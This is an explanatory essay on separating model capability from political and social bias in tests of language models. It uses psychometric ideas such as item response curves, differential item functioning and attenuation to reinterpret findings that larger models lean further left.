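# Separating capability from bias in tests of AI political and social slant

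## What a slant test measures and how ability gets into the score

Researchers test large language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, for political and social slant by asking them sets of questions and checking whether the answers favour one political side or social group. Some of these tests began as questionnaires for people, and researchers wrote others specifically for machines. The difficulty with all of them is that a model's answers depend not only on its slant but also on how well it understands the question, follows the instructions and knows the facts. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures qualities nobody can observe directly, has worked on much the same difficulty in school and job tests since the 1960s.

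### From 62 answers to a point on a map

The usual example of a slant test is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, public since 2001, with 62 statements and four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A formula turns the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one for economic left to right and the other for libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers prompt a model with the statements and plot its coordinates. Large chatbots have mostly landed in the libertarian-left quadrant.

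The official formula is secret. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) recovered it by sending 372 randomly completed questionnaires to the website and fitting weights to the coordinates it returned. By their count, 18 statements affect the economic coordinate and 43 affect the social one. The remaining statement, about whether a free market needs curbs on monopolies, affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement, and the social coordinate by an average of 0.47 points for a social statement.

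The score is a weighted sum, so any 62 answers will produce one, even if the model understood none of the statements. The score reflects slant only if the model interprets the statements and the answer options correctly. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a statement that people do not choose where they are born and are therefore foolish to take pride in their country. The model has to recognise this as a claim about patriotism, keep track of a negated premise, and work out that "disagree" rejects the conclusion.

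Some models handle negation poorly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 648 pairs of sentences to complete, each pair differing only by a word such as "not". Guessing between the two candidate answers gets 50%. The models got 92–97% of the plain sentences right but only 45–58% of the negated ones, with failures such as completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The word "not" did shift the odds in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs, so the models registered the negation, but later stages of processing outweighed its effect. A questionnaire records only the final answer. The six include fairly small models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the leading systems presumably handle sentences this simple. Slant studies often include small models too. Those tested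 by Debevc and colleagues ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

The answer format can also affect the score, because a model that cannot match its view to the four options may fall back on an answering habit, such as agreeing, refusing or picking a given option whatever the statement. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, well into the authoritarian range. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that rephrasing the prompt around the statements moved the scores significantly. Fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts) did too, and the shifts were no different for politically rich texts than for neutral ones. The researchers argue that people do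 not behave like this and that the test may therefore be invalid for models. The claim about people is too strong, since survey researchers have documented wording effects for decades, but a score that moves after training on neutral texts is hard to interpret as a measure of political views.

Finally, some questions require political knowledge. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, tested this knowledge separately from political bias. They took 4,788 official positions of 64 German parties from the Wahl-O-Mat, a state-run website that helps voters compare parties, and had 39 models predict whether each party agreed, disagreed or was neutral. The best models got 67.1% right, compared with 47.5% for answering "agree" every time. A model could understand what a policy such as a speed limit does without knowing which parties support it. But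 any slant test in which the model compares parties, or answers as a supporter of one, depends on knowledge of party positions.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reasonably defends its use of the Political Compass by citing earlier work by David Rozado, who found that models lean the same way on a range of questionnaires. Confusion alone would be unlikely to produce that agreement, so the agreement is evidence of slant in the models that do lean. It is less useful for interpreting a model near the centre of the map, which may be moderate, guessing, or giving strong answers that cancel out.

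### Terms, and two families of test

An item is one question or statement in a test. The respondent is whoever answers it, here usually one language model. A latent trait is an unobserved quantity that researchers estimate from the pattern of answers. Intelligence is the standard example. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) uses it to distinguish the construct, which is what one wants to know about, from its operationalisation, an imperfect stand-in such as an IQ test.

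Slant tests involve two latent traits, slant and ability. Slant is a systematic tendency of a model's answers to favour one political side or social group. Ability is how well the model understands an item, reasons about it and has the knowledge it requires. Neither definition assumes that a model has beliefs. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, likewise treats traits in language models as measurable patterns of response, without claiming that there is a mind behind them.

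Ability means ability at a particular task. In the German party test, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini tied for first place with 67.1%, while the larger GPT-4o scored 62.4%. Ranking the two by model size or a general benchmark would have put them in the wrong order for this task.

Slant tests use either opinion items, like those of the Political Compass, which have no right answer, or items with a right answer, where researchers look at which side the errors favour. Ye and colleagues describe a similar division in human testing between personality tests, which measure how someone typically behaves, and cognitive tests, on which a higher score means a better performance. Slant items with right answers combine the two, since they look like cognitive test items but researchers use them to measure a tendency.

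The best-known items of this kind are in the benchmark *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Each item describes a short scene with two people, for instance a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club, and asks a question such as who was forgetful. The options are the two people and some version of "unknown". In half the items, the scene doesn't give enough information to answer, so "unknown" is correct. The other half add a sentence that provides the answer. When the models of 2021 got the ambiguous items wrong, their errors matched the stereotype between 56% of the time (RoBERTa-Base, a small model) and 77% (UnifiedQA, a large one). Errors unrelated to the stereotype would match it half the time.

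Ability affects the two families of tests differently. Opinion items have no wrong answers, so a model that doesn't understand them still gets coordinates, and nothing in the score reveals the confusion. Items with right answers do measure accuracy, but the slant score depends on the model making errors. A model with perfect accuracy on BBQ has a bias score of zero by construction, whatever associations it has learned.

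A model may also know more about one side than the other. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested whether models reject false claims about German parties, and compared rejection rates at each level of model knowledge. Where OpenAI's GPT model held strong and correct beliefs, it rejected 56.9% of the false claims about the far-right AfD and 51.6% of those about the far-left Die Linke. The paper interprets this difference as bias against the far right. But the same model held no false beliefs about the two right-leaning parties and some about the left-leaning ones, so a raw comparison of errors by party would have mixed what the model knew with how it treated each side. Comparing rejection rates at the same level of knowledge was the right approach, and psychometrics has a formal version of it.

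### The item curve

That version starts from a curve for each item. The most common is the two-parameter logistic model, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) traces to Frederic Lord in 1952 and Allan Birnbaum in 1968:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the respondent answers the item correctly. θ (theta) is the respondent's ability, on a scale where zero is usually the average respondent's ability. The item's difficulty, b, is measured on the same scale and is the ability at which P is one half. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply P rises with ability around that point.

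Suppose an item has b = 0.5 and a = 1.5. For a model with θ = 2, a(θ − b) = 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so P = 1/(1 + exp(−2.25)), or about 0.90. For a model with θ = −1, a(θ − b) = −2.25 and P is about 0.10. This item separates the two models very well. If a is only 0.5, the probabilities become 0.68 and 0.32, and a single answer is much weaker evidence of which model is more able. Estimates of θ take this into account. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) explains that, for medical exam questions, a right answer to a hard item with high discrimination raises a model's estimated ability more than a right answer to an easy one.

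The curve fits language models fairly well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied it to eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer, and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark. That rules out the simpler model Georg Rasch published in 1960, in which all items have the same discrimination. Adding a floor for lucky guesses improved one standard measure of fit on only one of the eight benchmarks. The floor probably matters more for items like those in BBQ, where a blind guess among three options is right a third of the time.

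The same formula works for opinion items. θ is now slant, with right-wing as positive, and P is the probability of the right-wing answer. The parameter b is how far right a respondent must be before that answer becomes more likely than not. (Items with four answer options need several such curves, but the logic is the same.) The formula has only one θ, but a language model's answer depends on both its slant and its ability. If a model cannot understand the statement and picks a side at random, it behaves as though a were zero. Then exp(0) is 1, so P is one half at every level of slant. If the model answers a whole questionnaire this way, its estimated slant will tend to fall somewhere in the middle.

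### Impact and differential item functioning

Suppose that 70% of the pupils at one school solve a fractions problem and only 50% at another. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) The gap is not evidence that the problem is biased, because the second school may have taught less arithmetic. In that case its pupils really are weaker at arithmetic, and the problem measures the difference correctly. Psychometricians use the term "impact" for a real difference between groups in the trait being tested.

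Comparing pupils who are equally good shows whether an item is at fault. If 60% of the pupils who scored 12 out of 20 on the whole test solve the fractions problem at each school, the item works the same way for both groups. But suppose that, among pupils with that same score, 60% at the school where everybody plays cricket solve a word problem about a cricket match, and 40% at the other school do. The word problem then shows differential item functioning (DIF), which means that respondents who are equal on the matching variable, here the total score, answer the item differently depending on their group. The two groups are called the reference group and the focal group.

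A political item can partly measure reading comprehension, much as a maths item can partly measure English. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) examined a maths test taken by adults in the United States and found two items that favoured people with a strong English-language background over people of equal maths ability with a weaker one. It estimated maths ability from the other ten items. It traced the advantage to vocabulary, but only by making causal assumptions that the usual methods do not make. Those methods flag an item without identifying why it favours one group. *Inference on Generalized Latent Variable Models with High-Dimensional Responses and Covariates* (2026) flagged many items in PISA, the international school test, for differences by country and test language, most often in reading, and recommends that experts review them.

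The idea came out of American civil rights law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) recounts how the Civil Rights Act of 1964 raised suspicions that school and hiring tests illegally discriminated. In 1966 T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service defined a test as biased against a group if a single prediction line for everyone consistently predicts that group's later results too high or too low. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported institutions and found little bias of this kind. Researchers proposed many rival definitions over the next decade. In 1971 Richard Darlington proved that two of the leading ones could both hold only in special cases, and by the end of the 1970s the search for a general formula had mostly ended.

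Research on bias in single items lasted longer. In 1968, Cleary and Thomas Hilton looked for items that functioned differently by race and social class. In 1979, Janice Scheuneman gave the definition that lasted, which calls an item unbiased if people of the same ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. Test makers can't observe ability directly, so they match people on their total test score. This is convenient but slightly circular, since a test full of faulty items gives a faulty total score. In 2019, Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart in machine learning to this analysis of differential item functioning (DIF). By November 2026, there was one for language-model benchmarks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated items with their English originals and found significant DIF in an average of 48% of the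 items in a school-maths benchmark and 32% of those in a broad knowledge test.

### Checking a slant score against ability

DIF concerns single items, but the whole score can also be misleading, as van der Wal and colleagues describe. A small model may get a lower bias score than a large one because it is less biased, or because it did not understand the prompts and answered more or less at random. In the second case, its answers cannot differ by gender or party, so the test finds no bias.

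Psychometricians use a check called divergent validity, which requires that a measure not correlate strongly with things it is not meant to measure. For a slant test, the obvious thing to check is general capability. Researchers can vary the difficulty of the underlying task, or control for how capable the models are, and see how the bias score changes. If the score mostly follows capability, the test may be measuring capability instead of slant.

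However, a correlation does not settle the matter. Van der Wal and colleagues give the example of grammatical gender, where a strong correlation with a gender-bias score is evidence for or against the score depending on whether one treats grammatical gender as part of the bias. Capability raises a similar problem. On BBQ, the more capable models' errors were more stereotyped. These models may have absorbed the stereotypes more thoroughly, or the weaker models' errors may have been closer to noise, and both could easily be true.

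A task where the right behaviour is known in advance helps separate ability from slant. Debevc and colleagues told their models to answer the Political Compass as a supporter of each corner of the map in turn. The larger models moved towards the assigned corners, though not equally well in every direction. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, chose answers on the requested side about half the time in every role, as it would by guessing. It had scored the same with no role, so its position near the centre of the map is not evidence of moderate politics.

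## How weak ability moves a slant score

A model that guesses on a questionnaire still gets a score, so the first step is to find out what score guessing produces. Researchers can do this with artificial respondents whose answers have no political content, such as one that answers at random, one that always agrees and one that always picks "neutral". They score these respondents with the same program they use for the models. A real model's score is hard to interpret without these baseline scores.

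### Where empty answers land

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) compared 24 chatbots with a random respondent on 11 political questionnaires. The chatbots mostly scored left of centre, averaging −3.69 on the economic axis of the Political Compass and −4.19 on the social axis. The random respondent scored close to the centre, as did five base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The base models failed to give a valid answer 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the chatbots. Even when their answers seemed valid, the program that sorted them into options agreed with Rozado's own reading in only 56% of a sample, compared with 93% for the chatbots. Rozado therefore called the base-model result inconclusive. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) again found base models near the centre on three questionnaires, but very mildly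 left of it on three other kinds of measure. It suggested that incoherent answers might explain the difference.

One random questionnaire is not enough to locate the landing point. Debevc and colleagues calculated that random answers to the Political Compass average zero on both axes, with a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social one. The standard deviations are therefore about 2.0 and 1.2 points. Nearly a third of random questionnaires would land more than two points from the economic centre, far enough to look like a mild political view. Averaging several hundred of them gives the landing point, and their spread shows roughly how far chance could move the score of a model that took the test once.

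Where a weak model's score lands also depends on the scoring formula. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with fixed constants of 0.38 for the economic axis and 2.41 for the social axis, and divides the scores by 8.0 and 19.5 respectively. If random answers score zero, the constants must be offsetting item weights that lean to one side. A program that skips unreadable answers drops the weights for those items but keeps the constants. If it skipped every item, the social coordinate would be 2.41 if the program adds the constant after dividing, or 0.12 if it adds it before. Skipped items are a real possibility, since Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer to at least 29% of the statements in Russian. Running a blank questionnaire through the program is safer than assuming it scores zero.

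A respondent that always gives the same answer can land much further from the middle. On the economic axis, agreement counts as right-wing on nine statements and left-wing on nine, so the effects of constant disagreement cancel out. The social statements split 31 to 12, which leaves 19 uncancelled. Each moves the score by about 0.23 points, or roughly 4.5 points in total, which accounts for the size of the constant "strongly disagree" respondent's score of +4.36. The plus sign places this respondent on the authoritarian side, but it is probably an error. In the same study, a prompt that made models readier to agree moved their social scores in the authoritarian direction, so constant disagreement should produce a libertarian score.

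### Attenuation

Most weak models are somewhere between a random respondent and a competent one. Suppose a model answers from the content of the statement on a share r of the items and at random on the rest. Let T be the score it would get if it answered every item from content, and R the average score of random answers. If the score is a sum over items, and the items the model understands are typical of the whole test, then on average

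score = rT + (1 − r)R

Subtracting R from both sides gives

score − R = r(T − R)

The model's distance from the random point, the score that random answers would give, shrinks by the factor r. This effect is called attenuation. For example, a model might score −6 on the economic axis if it understood every item. If it understands only half of them and R is zero, it scores −3 on average. A model that understands every item but has milder views could get the same score.

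A model that cannot follow a statement may fall back on a fixed answer instead of guessing. R is then the score it would get by giving that answer to every statement. Suppose a model with no social slant answers "strongly disagree" to half the Political Compass because it cannot follow the statements. It would score about 2.2 points from the centre, an apparent slant created by weak reading ability. A model may also read some statements backwards, for instance by missing a "not". When R is zero, each reversed answer cancels a correct one. If 70% of answers follow the content, 10% reverse it and 20% are random, the score shrinks to 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of its full size.

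### A 9% lean and a 22% lean

In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the 38 statements from the German Wahl-O-Mat for the 2025 federal election. The models received the statements in German and in English translation, and could answer yes, neutral or no. The researchers concluded that left-leaning bias increases with the number of parameters. The average lean was 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for those with 70 billion.

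These percentages come from a two-step calculation. For each statement, the model earns one point with a party that gave the same answer, half a point with a party whose answer was one step away, and nothing with a party that gave the opposite answer. The average over the 38 statements is the model's alignment with that party. Exler and colleagues then put the five main parties in the Bundestag on a line in seating order: Die Linke at −1, the centre-left SPD at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the centre-right CDU/CSU at 0.5 and the AfD at 1. The score is the average of these positions, weighted by the model's alignment with each party.

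Llama 3 70B in English had alignments of 79.0% with Die Linke, 69.7% with both the SPD and the Greens, 38.2% with the CDU/CSU and 25.0% with the AfD. The weighted sum is −79.0 − 34.9 + 0 + 19.1 + 25.0 = −69.8. Dividing by the total alignment of 281.6 gives about −0.25, a left lean of 25%. The score counts the Greens as the exact centre, which is politically odd, and this means that agreeing with them makes a left lean look smaller.

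Neither random nor all-neutral answers would produce much of a lean. Against a party that said yes or no, a random answer earns one, half or no point with equal probability, for an average of one half. A neutral answer always earns one half. Both respondents therefore align about 50% with every party, and because the five positions add up to zero, their scores are close to zero. The parties' own neutral answers shift this slightly. As a hypothetical example, if Die Linke had been neutral on four more statements than the AfD, and the other parties had balanced out, an all-neutral respondent would lean about 2% left. A respondent that always says yes could score further from zero, depending on how many of the statements each party supports.

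So there is a rival explanation for the trend, which Exler and colleagues did not test. The small models may have the same political position as the large ones but answer from content less often. Since 9 divided by 22 is 0.41, small models that answered from content on about 41% of the statements, and at random or neutrally on the rest, would also score 9%. (The formula is not quite exact here, because total alignment is also lower for random answers. Allowing for that brings the figure to a little under 40%.)

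Each model's score can be recalculated from the alignments in the paper, and the results show differences that the group averages hide. Mistral 7B answered "neutral" to all but three statements in English and scored 2% left, a lean that three yes-or-no answers could produce by themselves. Averaged over both languages, it scored 4%, compared with 11% for Llama 2 7B and 13% for Llama 3 8B. The 70-billion-parameter versions of the two Llama models scored 19% and 24%, so within each generation the small model shows about 56% of the large one's lean. This comparison is fairer than the one between group averages. It also makes the rival explanation less demanding, because the small models would need to answer from content more often than not.

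Chance can also move a score. A random respondent's score on 38 statements would have a standard deviation of up to about 8%. It would reach that maximum if Die Linke and the SPD opposed the CDU/CSU and the AfD on every statement. The 8% that Llama 2 7B scored in German is therefore weak evidence of anything other than chance. The average over all the small models and both languages is harder to attribute to chance.

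The assumption that the items a model understands are typical does not always hold. The 32-billion-parameter model s1 gave no neutral answers in English and leaned 17% left. In German, it gave 21 neutral answers. If these had replaced a random 21 of its 38 English answers, its German score would have been about 17% × 17/38, or 8%, but it was 13%. The model may have kept its positions on the statements that divide the parties most, or it may have changed other answers too. Either way, r is better treated as a rough guide than as a measurement.

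Rewording the statements would help decide between the two explanations, because an answer based on content should stay the same when the statement is paraphrased and switch from yes to no when it is reversed. Repeating the identical prompt would not help, since a model can give the same arbitrary answer every time. If a small Llama answers from content on 56% of statements and picks at random among three options on the rest, its answers to two paraphrases should match on 0.56 + 0.44/3, or about 71%, of the statements. If they match on nearly all statements and switch when the statements are reversed, its smaller lean is probably real. Researchers could also test directly whether each model understands what a statement proposes, then compare small and large models on the statements both understand.

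### Slant relative to ability

Debevc and colleagues provide the closest test of Exler's result, though they did not set out to test it. For each of eight models, they measured the share of Political Compass items on which the model's most likely answer pointed towards a given side. They balanced the social items so that guessing, or always giving the same answer, would give a share of 50%. With no role assigned, the share of libertarian answers on the social axis rose from 50% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 70% in the largest, and from 55% to 69% across the Qwen 3 models.

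The models' answers in assigned roles measure one relevant ability, which is how well a model can read a statement and pick the answer that suits a role. Averaging two opposite roles, libertarian left and authoritarian right, works best because a model that ignored the instructions and gave its own views would do well in one role and equally badly in the other, for an average of 50%. The table shows how far each model exceeded 50% on the social axis, with no role and on average across these two roles. The last column shows the ratio of the two figures.

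| Model | Libertarian lean with no role (points above 50%) | Ability to follow a role (points above 50%) | Lean divided by ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 | 32.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10 | 15.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 14 | 24 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 19 | 32 | 0.6 |

The lean nearly quadruples between the smallest and largest Qwen models, but the ratio hardly changes. That is what attenuation predicts. On the economic axis the ratios are more erratic, partly because the small models barely exceeded 50% in either condition, but they do not rise with size there either. (The table leaves out Gemma 3 1B, since its ratio would be zero divided by zero.)

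This evidence is only suggestive. Playing a role is harder than reading a statement, so the measure probably understates the small models' reading ability, which would inflate their ratios. The models also come from only two families, and those within each family share much of their design and training. Still, these figures suggest that most of the growth in measured slant could come from growth in ability.

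### What other studies find about size

Other studies of model size have had mixed results. Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024), in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five of the same models as Exler and colleagues, using the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2024 European election. In German, Llama 3 70B aligned 88.2% with the Greens and 21.1% with the AfD. The small models' alignments were mostly more moderate, and Llama 2 7B in English answered "neutral" so consistently that the Wahl-O-Mat could not score it. Yet with a different prompt and the later election's statements, Llama 2 7B leaned 14% left in English. How readily a model takes a position evidently depends a lot on how it is asked.

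Llama 3 8B is the more informative case because it never answered "neutral" in English. Its alignment with the libertarian Pirate Party was 84.2%, close to the larger Llama 3 model's 85.5%, though the gap was wider for the pro-European party Volt (81.6% against 90.8%). This small model, at least, could express much the same position as the large one. In the later study it also took a side on every English statement, but it scored only half as far left as Llama 3 70B. Taking a side on a statement doesn't prove that a model understood it.

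Gurgurov and colleagues tested seven models from three families on the Political Compass in 14 languages, using 11 paraphrases of the prompt around each statement. In all three families, the larger models generally scored further to the libertarian left, with exceptions in languages such as Turkish and Slovenian. Aya Expanse 8B's scores were scattered around the centre, across several quadrants depending on the language, while the 32B model's scores for nearly all the languages formed one tight cluster. Attenuation would explain the move away from the centre. But the smaller Aya model's scores varied little between paraphrases within a language, so it was not simply making a new guess each time. It may have had stable answering habits that differed by language, or it may have held different positions in different languages. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*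 (2025) also found that GPT-4 was more consistent across languages than GPT-3.5 but no more neutral.

The trend also appears in tests other than questionnaires. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from the news and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person named. The name should not affect the answer, but the models rated left-wing and centrist politicians more favourably than far-right ones, and the differences were larger for Qwen 72B and Llama 3 70B than for the smaller versions.

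The larger models were also more accurate at judging sentiment. A model that guesses the sentiment of a sentence cannot systematically favour anyone, so weak ability attenuates the slant score here too. A model also can only favour a party's politicians if it recognises them. When Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the names with invented ones that kept each politician's gender, birth year and country, the political differences largely disappeared.

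They also reported an inconsistency score, which measures how much a model's answers vary when only the name changes. Guessing raises this score, because random answers vary a lot, but it lowers the measured preference for one side. A weak model could therefore look more biased than a strong one on the inconsistency score and less biased on the preference score, even though both are calculated from the same answers.

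The main contrary result comes from *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which put American survey questions to 43 models and found no significant effect of size on political orientation. The paper subtracts the share of pro-Republican answers from the share of pro-Democratic ones, then multiplies the difference by a factor that falls as the answers become more mixed. Guessing therefore shrinks this score more than it shrinks the plain difference. Suppose a model would give only pro-Democratic answers if it understood everything, but guesses among three options half the time. The plain difference falls from 1 to 0.5, and the multiplied score falls from 1 to about 0.1. If the small models had been guessing a lot, guessing should have pulled their scores strongly towards zero.

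The absence of a size effect is therefore some evidence that the small models coped with these questions, which are more direct than many Political Compass statements. Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters got nearly identical scores, −0.37 and −0.39, slightly on the Republican side. But the test could easily have missed a modest trend. Peng and colleagues could include only the open models, 30 at most, because companies do not publish the size of closed ones. They also reduced the scores to three categories, which discards most of the differences that would show a size effect.

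Larger models do not always move left, either. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning news articles to summarise, so a neutral model's summaries would be about one third of each kind. Llama 3 models produced between 50% and 56% right-leaning output, with no clear trend by size. The smallest Gemma 3 model came fairly close to an even split, while larger ones shifted to the right. On the Political Compass, the smallest Gemma 3 model was also near neutral, but larger ones moved steadily left. If greater ability reveals an existing slant, the slant it reveals seems to depend on the task.

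More recent systems still mostly lean left on tests of political positions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with actual parliamentary votes and found that state-of-the-art models were consistently left-leaning or centrist, with a bias against right-wing conservative parties. Leading models presumably understand nearly all such motions, so r should be close to one and attenuation should matter little. A score near the centre is therefore harder to attribute to a failure to understand the motions.

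### Moderates and guessers

Survey researchers have seen this problem in human voters. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On some questions, the answers changed as though a minority held firm views and everyone else chose at random. Someone who answers at random lands near the middle of a left–right scale without holding moderate views.

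A score in the middle can reflect centrist views as well as guessing. In "Moderates" (2023), Anthony Fowler and colleagues used American survey respondents' whole pattern of answers to sort them into three groups: those whose answers fit a position on the left–right scale, those whose views the scale describes badly, and those who answered more or less at random. Many respondents who gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers held centrist views. The score alone could not have separated these groups.

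The same approach works for models. Gemma 3 1B scored at the centre of the Political Compass, but it chose one of the two "strongly" options on nearly 80% of items, so its score came from strong answers that cancelled out. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, it chose those options on only 21% of economic items and 26% of social ones. Rozado drew the same distinction between models that landed near the centre. The base models' contradictory answers seemed to cancel out, while a version of GPT-3.5 that Rozado had fine-tuned on deliberately moderate political writing seemed to hold moderate positions on most topics.

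## Deciding which models to compare and what to hold equal

Whether to adjust a slant score for ability depends on the claim the score is meant to support. The claim "Users of this model receive slanted answers" needs no adjustment, because it holds whether the slant comes from one-sided training or from a poor grasp of the other side's policies. The claim "This developer's models lean more than equally able models" does need one, because it compares models at the same level of ability.

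### One data set, two claims

Suppose developer A offers three strong models and one weak one, while developer B offers one strong model and three weak ones. Suppose also that the strong models understand 90% of the items on a questionnaire and lean 18% left, while the weak ones understand 50% and lean 10% left.

A's models lean 16% left on average and B's lean 12%. The four-point gap comes entirely from A having more strong models, which lean further left than weak ones. A's strong models lean exactly as far as B's strong model, and the weak models also match, so A's models don't lean more than equally able models from B. A's users still receive left-leaning answers, and the average understates how far those answers lean if most users choose the strong models.

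Models with equal scores can also differ in bias. If a weak model and a strong one both show a 10% lean, the weak model probably leans more than other models of its ability, because attenuation has shrunk its score more.

Test designers faced the same choice fifty years ago. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that Darlington compared several definitions of a fair test in 1971. One required that scores not correlate with group membership at all. Another required only that they not correlate after controlling for the quality being tested. Robert Thorndike argued the same year that fairness depends on the inferences people draw from the scores, not on a comparison of the groups' averages.

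### Choosing the groups

Researchers most often compare developers or their countries. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 models, twelve from American developers and twelve from Chinese ones, refused to help with gaining power or taking it from others. Refusal is not the same as slant, but the design is a good example of how to compare countries. The researchers also tested every model on graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and on broad knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro), and averaged the two accuracies. The American models averaged 58.2 and the Chinese models 60.4, so general ability was unlikely to explain much of any difference in refusals between the two groups.

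The odds of refusal were 2.3 times as high for the Chinese models, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). Calculating back from the p-value gives a range compatible with the data that runs from roughly equal odds to nearly six times the odds. The result is weak evidence of a difference, but it supports that conclusion better than it supports the conclusion that the models refuse equally often.

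The study also included control requests, which models tend to refuse even though they shift no power. The gap between the two countries' models was significantly larger on the power requests than on these controls. I put more weight on this comparison than on the matched averages, because a model that refuses readily, or that fails to engage (which counted as a refusal), should do so on the controls too.

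Claims about users also require weighting the models by how much people use them. Martorell and colleagues weighted some of their results this way, using a month of traffic from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. One of the 24 models received 40% of the weight, so the weighted results depend heavily on it.

Another option is to compare a base model with its post-trained version, the chatbot produced by further training. The two share most of their knowledge, which helps the comparison, but post-training also changes how a model answers. According to *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), base versions of Llama and OLMo did not give yes-or-no answers when simply asked a question, so they had no slant score to compare.

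Post-training can also make a model more likely to choose "neutral", which can lower its score on a test of consistency. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measured how consistent models' political stances were. The base version of Gemma 3 12B scored 60.8% and gave neutral answers 3.1% of the time, while the post-trained version scored 49.5% and gave them 22.1% of the time. Without neutral and "not sure" answers, the base version scored 67.8% and the post-trained version 68.2%.

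Researchers can also compare a single model's accuracy on questions whose true answers suit the left with its accuracy on questions whose true answers suit the right. This holds the model's general ability equal, but the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. If the questions with answers that suit the left are easier, even an impartial model will seem to lean left. Estimating difficulty from other models' answers is risky, because a left-leaning slant shared by most models would make the questions with answers that suit the right look harder than they are.

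Researchers making any of these comparisons must also decide what counts as one respondent. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that language models have no obvious equivalent of the individual test-taker. Two fine-tuned versions of the same model could count as two respondents or as one respondent tested twice.

### What to match on

General benchmark scores are the easiest measure to get for matching models, and matching on them avoids crude comparisons between very strong and very weak models. But some of the skills they test, such as graduate-level physics, have little to do with reading a statement about rent control. In the German party test described earlier, for example, GPT-4o Mini did better than the larger GPT-4o.

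*Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) shows mathematically that an incomplete matching variable can make a difference appear where there is none. Suppose one group of models scores 80 in science and 60 in reading, and another scores 60 in science and 80 in reading. Both average 70, so they look equally able on a general benchmark. But the second group will do much better on political items that depend only on reading, and an analyst who had matched the groups on their average could easily mistake this for slant.

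Testing whether the model understands political text is closer to what is needed. Researchers could ask it what a statement proposes, or which answer a supporter of the proposal would give. This would detect a model that misses a "not" or misreads the answer options, but it would not detect gaps in political knowledge. Researchers would also need to check these questions for slant, since asking what an immigration policy "really" does is partly a political question.

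A test of political knowledge can find those gaps. It should score each side separately, since a model may know more about one than the other. A worse problem is that a slanted model may get political facts wrong because of its slant, and matching models on those facts would then remove some of the slant the researcher wants to measure. Human testing may have had a similar problem with biased measures. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that later studies found that the SAT predicted higher college grades for Black students than they went on to get. One possible explanation is that the grades were even more biased than the SAT.

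The remaining candidate is a set of non-political items with the same form and difficulty as the political ones. A statement about school taxes might be paired with one about school timetables that has the same length, negation and four answer options. A model that misreads the wording or always agrees should do so on both. The non-political items don't test political knowledge or the effect of any training that makes a model cautious about politics in particular.

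*Poli-Bias* (2026) used a simpler control of this kind. It measured how much models' analyses of legally equivalent international conflicts changed when the countries were swapped, and then how much they changed when only the opening sentence was reworded. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest control score, 3.75, so much of its apparent bias was general inconsistency. Two Qwen3.5 models had ordinary control scores, but swapping the countries raised their scores by 2.11 and 1.73, the largest increases of any models.

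I think matched non-political items are the best default, with a separate knowledge test where the items require knowledge. Wallin and Huang recommend repeating an analysis with other plausible matching variables. This cannot show which variable is correct, but a result that appears with only one of them depends on the choice of variable.

### A slant on every item

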